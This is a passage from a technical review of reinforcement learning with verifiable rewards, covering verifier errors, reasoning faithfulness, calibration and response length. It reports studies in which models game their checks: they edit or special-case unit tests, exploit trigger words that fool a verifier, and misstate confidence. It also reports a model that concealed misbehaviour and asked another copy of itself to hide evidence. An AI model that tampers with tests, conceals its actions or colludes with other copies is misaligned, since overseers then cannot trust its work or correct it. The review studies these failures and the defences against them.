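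Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. This would explain the weak results on AIME 2025, but not gains in models that hadn't memorised the test.

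Some of the improvement may also come from how researchers measured the baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in several papers with official or standardised results, and *Spurious Rewards* was among the papers they questioned. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that adding meaningless placeholder text could raise its initial score considerably. If the prompt lowers the baseline, training can produce a large gain just by making the model less dependent on that prompt.

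*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to Qwen. It trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained strings of random tokens instead of questions. When the prompts also included an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real, held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps. Training without the instruction gave a sharply different result. The model had no problems to solve and no information about correctness, so training must have made it more likely to use an ability it already had, perhaps writing out its steps and finishing with an answer in the requested form.

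The effect of meaningless rewards also depends on the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model on only two types of task. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as still unresolved, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. All these studies give researchers a reason to include a run with random rewards before crediting an improvement to the verifier, and to test on questions newer than the model.

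### Whether the stated reasoning determines the answer

A chain of reasoning can be sound without being the cause of the answer that follows it, because the model may have reached the answer first. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A faithful chain can still be unsound, as when it accurately shows that the model reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes.

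In 2025, a team led by Yanda Chen at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the team checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Outcome training at first made models mention the hints more often, but the improvement levelled off while they were still leaving out many of the hints they had used.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured the connection between a model's reasoning and its final answer without using hints, on 40 kinds of generated puzzle. Its first score comes from cutting the chain of reasoning short at different points. The score is zero if the model gives its final answer the same probability at every cut, because the reasoning then had no effect on the answer. The second score is high if another model reaches the same answer from the chain, whether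 or not it also sees the question.

After training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower first score on 19 of the 40 tasks and a lower second score on 17. On 18 tasks, the first score ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to reason. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A fall in the second score is harder to interpret, because a chain that contains "rotate the matrix" may be an accurate description but is useless to a reader who can't see the matrix.

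The paper explains the low scores by showing that the model often didn't need to reason. On the tasks where both scores ended low, training the model to answer directly improved accuracy about as much as training it with a chain of thought, so the reward did not encourage it to use the chain.

Supervised training on a small set of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning raised both scores, and they continued to rise afterwards. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them. This needed no expert examples and reached the same final accuracy as ordinary outcome training. These rewards make the answer depend more on the written reasoning and make that reasoning easier to follow, but neither checks that its steps are valid.

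## When the checker can be satisfied without solving the task

A verifier that compares final answers can reward flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Verifiers also misjudge the answer itself. A false positive is an incorrect answer marked correct, and a false negative is a correct answer marked incorrect.

Unit tests and answer matching can each accept wrong solutions (false positives) and reject correct ones (false negatives). A function that should recognise prime numbers but returns "true" for every odd number passes tests on 3, 4, 7 and 8, although it is wrong about 9. A test can also reject a correct function because its name differs from the one the test calls. For answer matching, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a reference answer written as (6 - e²)/(6e²). A program that compares text would reject 1/e² -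 1/6, which is the same number. False positives are rarer in answer matching, but *Checking the Checkers*, which surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, mentions a matching program that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, at least 99% of the mathematics answers these programs accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% on general science questions. Language models used as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

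### Tests that reject correct programs

Unit tests are often too lenient, but they can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 real software repairs. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of these problems.

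In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so many valid repairs failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

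The audit concerns a benchmark, not a training set, and it covers problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

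Training on such tests would reward a model for guessing or remembering the expected function name, but not for a valid repair that lacked it. OpenAI found signs of such guessing or remembering in evaluation, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one, the model's reasoning drew on release notes for the later software version that introduced the parameter the tests required.

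### When errors are random

Suppose that a verifier's chance of accepting a rollout depends only on whether the rollout is right. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the chance that it accepts a right one, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If c is the probability that a rollout really is right, the pass rate that training sees is

p = c × TPR + (1 - c) × FPR = FPR + (TPR - FPR) c

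FPR is a constant, so it has no gradient, and

∇p = (TPR - FPR) ∇c

A right rollout gets an average reward equal to the verifier's true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong one gets the false positive rate (FPR), so the expected reward gap between them is TPR - FPR. With a perfect verifier the gap is 1. If the verifier accepts 90% of right rollouts and 20% of wrong ones, the gap is 0.7, and the expected REINFORCE update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier but is 70% as long.

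Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. In their simplest model, with only one right and one wrong outcome, the probability of being right changes at the rate

η × (TPR - FPR) / σ × (c(1 - c))²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of the gap determines the direction of learning. Above zero, the model improves, though usually more slowly than with a perfect verifier. At zero, it drifts. Below zero, training favours wrong answers, and more training makes the model worse.

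They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with about 10,000 Python problems, flipping the verdicts of a unit-test verifier at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. These are the results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs per setting:

| Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected | TPR - FPR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
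| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | -0.1 | 0.2% |

The change at zero is clear, but the collapse at -0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small gap. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the model wrote more responses over the length limit as it got worse. The software gave these a reward of zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered the gap further.

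The theory also predicts that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training if the gap is positive. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every noisy run was still behind when training stopped. The prediction assumes no KL penalty. With one, training settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the base model. That point depends on the gap, so a noisier verifier leads to lower final accuracy.

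At the same gap of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the speed of learning late in training, but their formulas predict faster late progress in the run with only false positives, which did worse. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a better candidate explanation. For a problem that the model really solves 13% of the time, the weight formula for groups of eight gives a push about 25% stronger when all the errors are false negatives than when they are all false positives.

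Random false positives also remove much of GRPO's emphasis on hard problems. With an error-free verifier and very large groups, a problem with a true pass rate of 0.01 gets about 5 times the weight of one at 0.5. If the verifier instead accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones, the ratio falls to about 1.2, because the accepted mistakes make rewards on the hard problem vary almost as much as those on the easier one.

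### Why the same error rate can do different amounts of harm

The effect of random errors also depends on how they are grouped. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and measured the average share of unit tests it passed on 90 others. When they flipped every result in a group of rollouts together, scores late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean runs at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At a 20% error rate, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than the clean runs to 1.8 points better.

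Flipping results separately for each rollout did more damage than flipping whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with separate flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 without errors. A whole-group flip reverses every advantage in the group, so at this error rate the average advantage is still 80% of its correct value. If every rollout in a group fails, a whole-group flip does no harm because the rewards are still equal. Separate flips can mark one of those failures as a success and give it a large advantage.

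Wrong reference answers cause a different kind of error, one that repeats every time the problem appears. The verifier always rejects the right answer and rewards a particular wrong one, so the reward gap on that problem is negative even if the verifier is accurate on average. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that a dataset other researchers had treated as entirely mislabelled contained correct answers. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on clean data. On a task that turns questions into database queries, real annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%. These results qualify the more optimistic findings with random flips, which give the model no consistent wrong answer to learn.

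### False successes under MaxRL

MaxRL is especially vulnerable to false positives on hard problems because it gives rare successes so much weight. Suppose all sixteen rollouts on a problem are wrong and the verifier flips each mark with probability 10%. The verifier then has an 81% chance of accepting at least one of them. If it accepts exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +15 under MaxRL, compared with +3.9 under GRPO. Random errors don't favour any particular wrong answer, so the resulting updates cancel on average, but they can move the model a long way first.

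The only direct test in a language model is small. For a Stanford student project, *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 50 steps, with one run per setting. Flipping 10% of the marks lowered pass@1 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from 51.3% to 29.8%, but pass@32 fell only from 78.0% to 74.0%. To save memory, they computed advantages from sixteen rollouts but trained on eight, keeping up to six that the verifier had accepted, which may have increased the harm from false positives.

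Their noisy language-model runs used only MaxRL, so they don't show whether it is more fragile than other algorithms. In a toy problem with twelve possible answers per question, a 20% error rate cut pass@1 by 62% for MaxRL and by 22% for REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. Giving less weight early in training to groups with few successes helped the language model most consistently. This gives up some of MaxRL's emphasis on hard problems until the model has more real successes to learn from.

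### Errors that a policy can repeat

A verifier error is systematic if it depends on a feature of the rollout, such as its format or a particular phrase. The policy can then learn to produce that feature. Reward hacking means getting the reward by satisfying the verifier without doing the intended task.

An original calculation shows how a nearly perfect verifier can fail this way. Suppose 1% of a model's rollouts contain a trick that the verifier always accepts, although the work is wrong. The other 99% are ordinary attempts, of which 20% are right, and the verifier judges all of these correctly. If training makes the trick more common without improving the ordinary attempts, the figures change as follows:

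| Rollouts with the trick | Accepted | Really right | TPR - FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 92% | 2% | 0.08 |

The model gets worse even though the gap stays positive throughout. The rule for random errors no longer applies because the false-positive rate now depends on what the model writes. At the start, rollouts that use the trick have an average GRPO advantage of about +1.95 in a large group, while ordinary attempts average about -0.02. A correct solution gets the same advantage as the trick, but the model has to find a different solution for each problem, whereas the trick may work on all of them.

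Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition. Let h be the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. The probability of real success is p(1 - h), and it changes at the rate

(1 - h) × (rate of change of p) - p × (rate of change of h)

With exact gradient ascent, p never falls. But real success still declines whenever the second term is larger, that is, when accepted errors replace correct work faster than overall acceptance rises.

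In their analysis, one force always favours accepted errors. These errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted rollouts, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. The other force can work for or against them, because an update that makes correct work more likely than rejected work may also favour accepted errors over correct work, or do the opposite.

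Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. Suppose the same model is trained with the same verifier in two worlds, and the verifier accepts some wrong answers in only one of them. The rollouts and rewards are the same in both, so no analysis of that record can tell the worlds apart. The theorem doesn't rule out detection by inspection, because a person who reads the programs and knows what they should do has information that isn't in the record.

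Experiments confirm that a policy can find such errors, but not that it always does. *Checking the Checkers* describes tests by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted any response containing a certain word. The model's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it, presumably because genuine attempts eventually passed more often. In another experiment, which used a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the same short opening phrase.

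Ordinary gaps in unit tests did less harm in one case. Training with incomplete tests raised the reward by 8.4 points without a real gain, but it barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps. The model may learn nothing it can reuse on the next problem from a program that happens to pass one weak set of tests.

### Reward hacking in code

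On normal coding tasks, it is hard to tell a real solution from one that only satisfies the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* by taking problems from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version, a single test requires the wrong result. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. They told the models to follow the specification and not to alter the tests, so any pass meant that the model had broken the instructions.

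GPT-5 passed 76% of real software repair tasks made impossible by one wrong test, and 54% of those made impossible by contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong test. Some models mainly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that recognised the test cases or interfered with how the tests compared results.

These rates don't show how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, because an honest model can't pass the tasks used here. The experiment also tested models that were already trained, so it doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from reinforcement learning. The instructions made a large difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt was loosely worded. When the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests, it cheated 1% of the time, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time under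 that prompt.

*Checking the Checkers* summarises more recent experiments that trained models in environments where they could alter the program that scored them. Two of eight models learned this kind of hacking from reinforcement learning alone. Researchers also fine-tuned six models on solutions of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of the six then started hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. In a separate experiment, a small model, Phi-4-mini, was hacking in 99.9% of rollouts by the end of training and solved 1.2% of the problems.

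### How cheating changes a capability estimate

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task prohibited as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

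| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The same attempts therefore produce estimates that differ by more than a factor of 20. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

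In its evaluation, METR also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and incidents that OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of it. This doesn't show that learning to cheat on tests caused the concealment. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without rewards for cheating and compare them on unrelated tasks. Neither METR's evaluation nor ImpossibleBench did this.

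### Defences and their measured limits

Hiding the tests is the simplest defence against code written to fit them. Zhong and colleagues found that it reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks, though the models could still cheat in other ways. Hidden tests must also stay hidden, and according to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used its intermediate submissions to extract information about them.

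Letting models stop and request human help can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's cheating rate on the repair tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Language models that reviewed the attempts caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on the more complex repairs.

Stricter tests can accept fewer wrong solutions but reject more correct ones. In one study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites wrongly rejected the reference solution. Better answer checkers bring modest gains. Adding a model-based check after a rule-based one improved accuracy by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Training judges to resist known tricks prevented all eight of the collapses researchers had seen before,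 but a new search still found text that fooled these judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

The proof assistant Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Requiring two verifiers to agree works well if their mistakes are independent. If one accepts 10% of wrong answers and the other 25%, together they accept 2.5%. Budianu and Bejar tested this by replaying recorded rollouts with 10% of the marks flipped and a language model as the second judge. The share of MaxRL's weight that went to wrong answers fell from 30.8% to 12.4%. They didn't use the judge during training, where the policy might have learned to fool it.

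Requiring agreement also rejects more correct work. If the two verifiers accept 90% and 94% of right answers, together they accept about 85%, so the gap between TPR and FPR rises only from 0.80 to 0.82. The second verifier adds no protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and different language models often do. One study in *Checking the Checkers* estimated that nine leading models used as judges were together worth about two independent votes.

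Audits provide reliable information, which the verifier lacks, about whether accepted work is right. Moya and colleagues use audit results to add a correction to each update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's influence, it makes accepted errors less likely and correct work more likely. In their language-model experiment, it reversed a decline in correctness. However, audits may need to be frequent. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough for a model that would otherwise have plateaued to improve after a delay. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trick.

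## Guessing, confidence and length

A binary outcome reward gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a confident wrong answer, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, so guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for tests that give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They compare language models to students who bluff in exams. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

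Training discourages refusals more strongly on questions the model answers correctly more often. A refusal never passes, so in a large GRPO group its advantage is -√(p / (1 - p)), where p is the pass rate. That is -3 at a pass rate of 0.9, -1 at 0.5 and only about -0.1 at 0.01. The penalty is therefore largest on questions the model can usually answer, where refusing is a mistake. It does harm when the habit of always answering spreads, through shared parameters, to questions the model can't answer.

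### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions of a test. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 - t). If the model's answer is right with probability c, its expected score is

c - (1 - c) t/(1 - t) = (c - t) / (1 - t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. For an answer that the model holds with 60% confidence, the rule gives:

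| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | -0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | -3.0 |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A cost of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

A penalty for wrong answers matters only because "I don't know" scores between a right answer and a wrong one. If a model always answers, changing the scores from 1 and 0 to 1 and -3 only rescales and shifts them, so the best policy stays the same.

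Kalai and colleagues meant the rule for evaluations, not for training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to let the model keep guessing. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't change this unless the main benchmarks also change.

### Training one model for many thresholds

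Other researchers have since used the rule as a training reward. A fixed penalty teaches a single threshold. TruthRL, for example, penalises a wrong answer by 1, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier attempt at a more flexible method, put a random threshold in each prompt and set the penalty to match, but the trained model gave about as many wrong answers whatever the threshold was.

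*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose three of four rollouts refuse and the fourth gives a wrong answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, that rollout's centred advantage is -0.75, and if the penalty is 9, it is -6.75. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both into -1.73, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It can have an effect only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and these were rare in training and became rarer.

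In some groups, GRPO also overrides the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. When one rollout answers and the other three refuse, the answer gets an advantage of +1.73 if it is right and -1.73 if it is wrong. On average, answering then has a positive advantage whenever confidence exceeds 50%, even if the prompt sets the threshold at 90%.

RLEC fixes this by centring the rewards without dividing them. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as t approaches 1, so without the division a few prompts with high thresholds could dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 - t)^b. This factor is positive and the same for every outcome, so answering still has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above t. With b = 1 and t = 0.9, the reward is 0.1 for a right answer and -0.9 for a wrong one. RLEC starts with b at 0, because the model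 most needs a strong signal early in training, and raises it steadily to 1 for stability.

He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average refusal rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold had little effect on the models trained with ordinary RLVR, TruthRL or Explicit Risk Thresholding.

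An accuracy of 81% is still well below the 90% threshold set in the prompt, so a user can't treat the threshold as a guarantee. Refusing also reduces the number of right answers. If those averages described a single set of questions, wrong answers would fall from about 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers from about 55% to 41%.

A developer can also reward refusals directly. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal 0.3, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence exceeds 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate values significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

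### Questions that have no answer

Refusing is the only right response to some problems, such as those that lack a necessary fact or contradict themselves. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four models on mathematics problems of this kind. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Reinforcement learning on ordinary problems lowered the refusal rate of all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate, for example, fell from 30% to 8% on the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a collection that people wrote and labelled.

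They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture:

| Model | UMWP refusals | GSM8K accuracy | AMC23 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
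| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Shi and colleagues' description of the loss of accuracy as minimal fits GSM8K but not AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the losses range from 3 to 10 points. The smallest model lost the most there and still hardly ever refused. It learned to refuse only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mixture. However, a half-and-half mixture cut Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%.

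The effect carried over to factual questions. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions such as where all the aliens are, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on this test, and their answerable benchmarks were all mathematical, so they can't rule out that the model had become too reluctant to answer factual questions in general.

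This reward is still binary, and it still encourages guessing on answerable problems. The expected reward for refusing is the probability that the problem is unanswerable, while the expected reward for answering is the probability of being right. If the model can tell that a problem is answerable but has only a 5% chance of solving it, guessing still has the higher expected reward. Training on unanswerable problems therefore teaches a model to recognise them more than to admit that an answerable problem is too hard.

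### Why sampling frequencies stop reflecting uncertainty

A binary reward also favours overcommitment when the model does answer. Suppose a model meets many questions that it can't tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Always saying A scores 0.60. Saying A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Every shift towards A raises the expected reward, so the best policy never says B. (This differs from the concentration among correct solutions, where the neglected alternative would also have passed.)

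Losing the 60:40 split matters to anyone who uses agreement between repeated samples as a sign of confidence. After enough training, sixteen samples would all be A, which looks like certainty, although A is wrong 40% of the time. MaxRL's logarithm would preserve the split, as it does for ambiguous images.

Confidence that a model states in words does not affect the reward. The verifier checks only the answer, so adding "I'm 60% sure" earns the same reward as adding "I'm 10% sure" or "I'm 100% sure". Training may still change the confidence a model states, but only as a side effect.

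In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence before and after training it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Their main measure, calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. After ordinary RLVR, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed complete certainty every time.

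The base model's calibration error was even higher, at 0.53, because it was nearly as confident but right only 40% of the time. Ordinary training therefore improved calibration on HotpotQA by improving accuracy. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, asks the model for a confidence q between 0 and 1 and subtracts the squared difference between q and the result. The rewards become

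right answer: 1 - (1 - q)²

wrong answer: -q²

If the answer is right with probability c, the expected reward simplifies to

c² - (q - c)²

The second term is zero only when q equals c, so the model does best on any given answer by stating its confidence honestly. Its average reward is then c², which increases with c, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. In the example with A and B, saying A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, saying A with 100% confidence earns 0.20, and saying B with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

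The reward needs both the correctness term and the squared-error penalty. With the penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would average -0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0, the maximum. A logarithmic penalty is also a standard way to reward honest probabilities, but combining it with the correctness reward doesn't always remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The same 60% answer would then average about -0.07, which is still lower than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

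Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can arise on practical datasets. They also show that, to prevent it, a reward must make honesty optimal and never score a wrong answer higher than a right one at the same stated confidence. RLCR narrowly meets these conditions. If the squared error counted twice as much, deliberate mistakes would earn more reward than honest answers on every question where the model's chance of being right was below 50%.

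The same paper connects these rewards to the rule for wrong answers. If an examiner draws the threshold t at random and the model answers only when its stated confidence exceeds t, averaging the resulting scores gives a reward for stated confidence. Honesty is optimal under any positive weighting of the thresholds. A weighting of 2(1 - t), which makes low thresholds more common, gives exactly the RLCR reward.

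On HotpotQA and the six other datasets, the results were:

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other datasets. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7% and calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

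A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave 62% confidence to every HotpotQA answer would have almost no calibration error and an average squared error of about 0.235. RLCR's average squared error was only modestly better, at 0.21. On mathematics, the separate confidence model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, though it requires training and running a second large model. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large.

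RLCR leaves the user to decide how much confidence is enough, while RLEC makes the model decide whether to answer. When He and colleagues compared the two methods, calibration was similar in a 4-billion-parameter model, but a 30-billion-parameter model was overconfident less often when trained with RLEC.

### Why reasoning gets longer

Part of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the model writing an analysis of its own uncertainty. This lengthened its responses on HotpotQA to an average of 249 tokens, compared with 92 for ordinary RLVR. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and accuracy barely changed, but calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

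A binary outcome reward does not penalise length. If a second page of working raises the pass rate from 0.60 to 0.61, training favours the second page, even though it doubles the computation needed for every answer. Training can therefore lengthen reasoning wherever this improves accuracy even slightly, and the reward gives no incentive to shorten reasoning that already succeeds.

GRPO adds a preference for length that has nothing to do with accuracy. Liu and colleagues point out that its usual form averages over the tokens of each response, which divides the response's advantage by its length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of -1, each token gets -0.01 in a 100-token answer and -0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training suppresses the tokens of the long answer less, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. Among right answers, training favours short ones because they get a stronger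 push per token.

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length. In the experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but after progress slowed they kept growing only under GRPO. So some of the growth seems to come from the task and some from the division by length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and tests it further. Training on both right and wrong responses led to longer outputs than training on right ones alone, as expected if weak penalties on long mistakes cause the extra length.

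The division also appears in code for PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't include it. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Given these findings, growth in response length is weak evidence that a model is reasoning better. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses became steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's base model wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's verify" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

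### Short paths through a maze

In navigation, too, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal is the same whether the agent takes a direct route of 20 moves or a detour of 40. The direct route's only advantage is that, like a short program, it is more likely to be found by chance early in training. Designers who want short paths usually discount later rewards or limit the number of steps. The figures that follow are original calculations.

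A discount multiplies the reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every move before the goal. With γ = 0.99, the 20-move route is worth 0.82 and the 40-move route 0.67, so the agent has a reason to take the short one. The discount also affects how much reliability the agent gives up for speed. Suppose the short route succeeds only 80% of the time and the long one always succeeds. With γ = 0.99, the long route is still slightly better, at 0.67 against 0.65. With γ = 0.95, the short route is better, at 0.29 against 0.13, so a stronger discount can make an agent fail more often.

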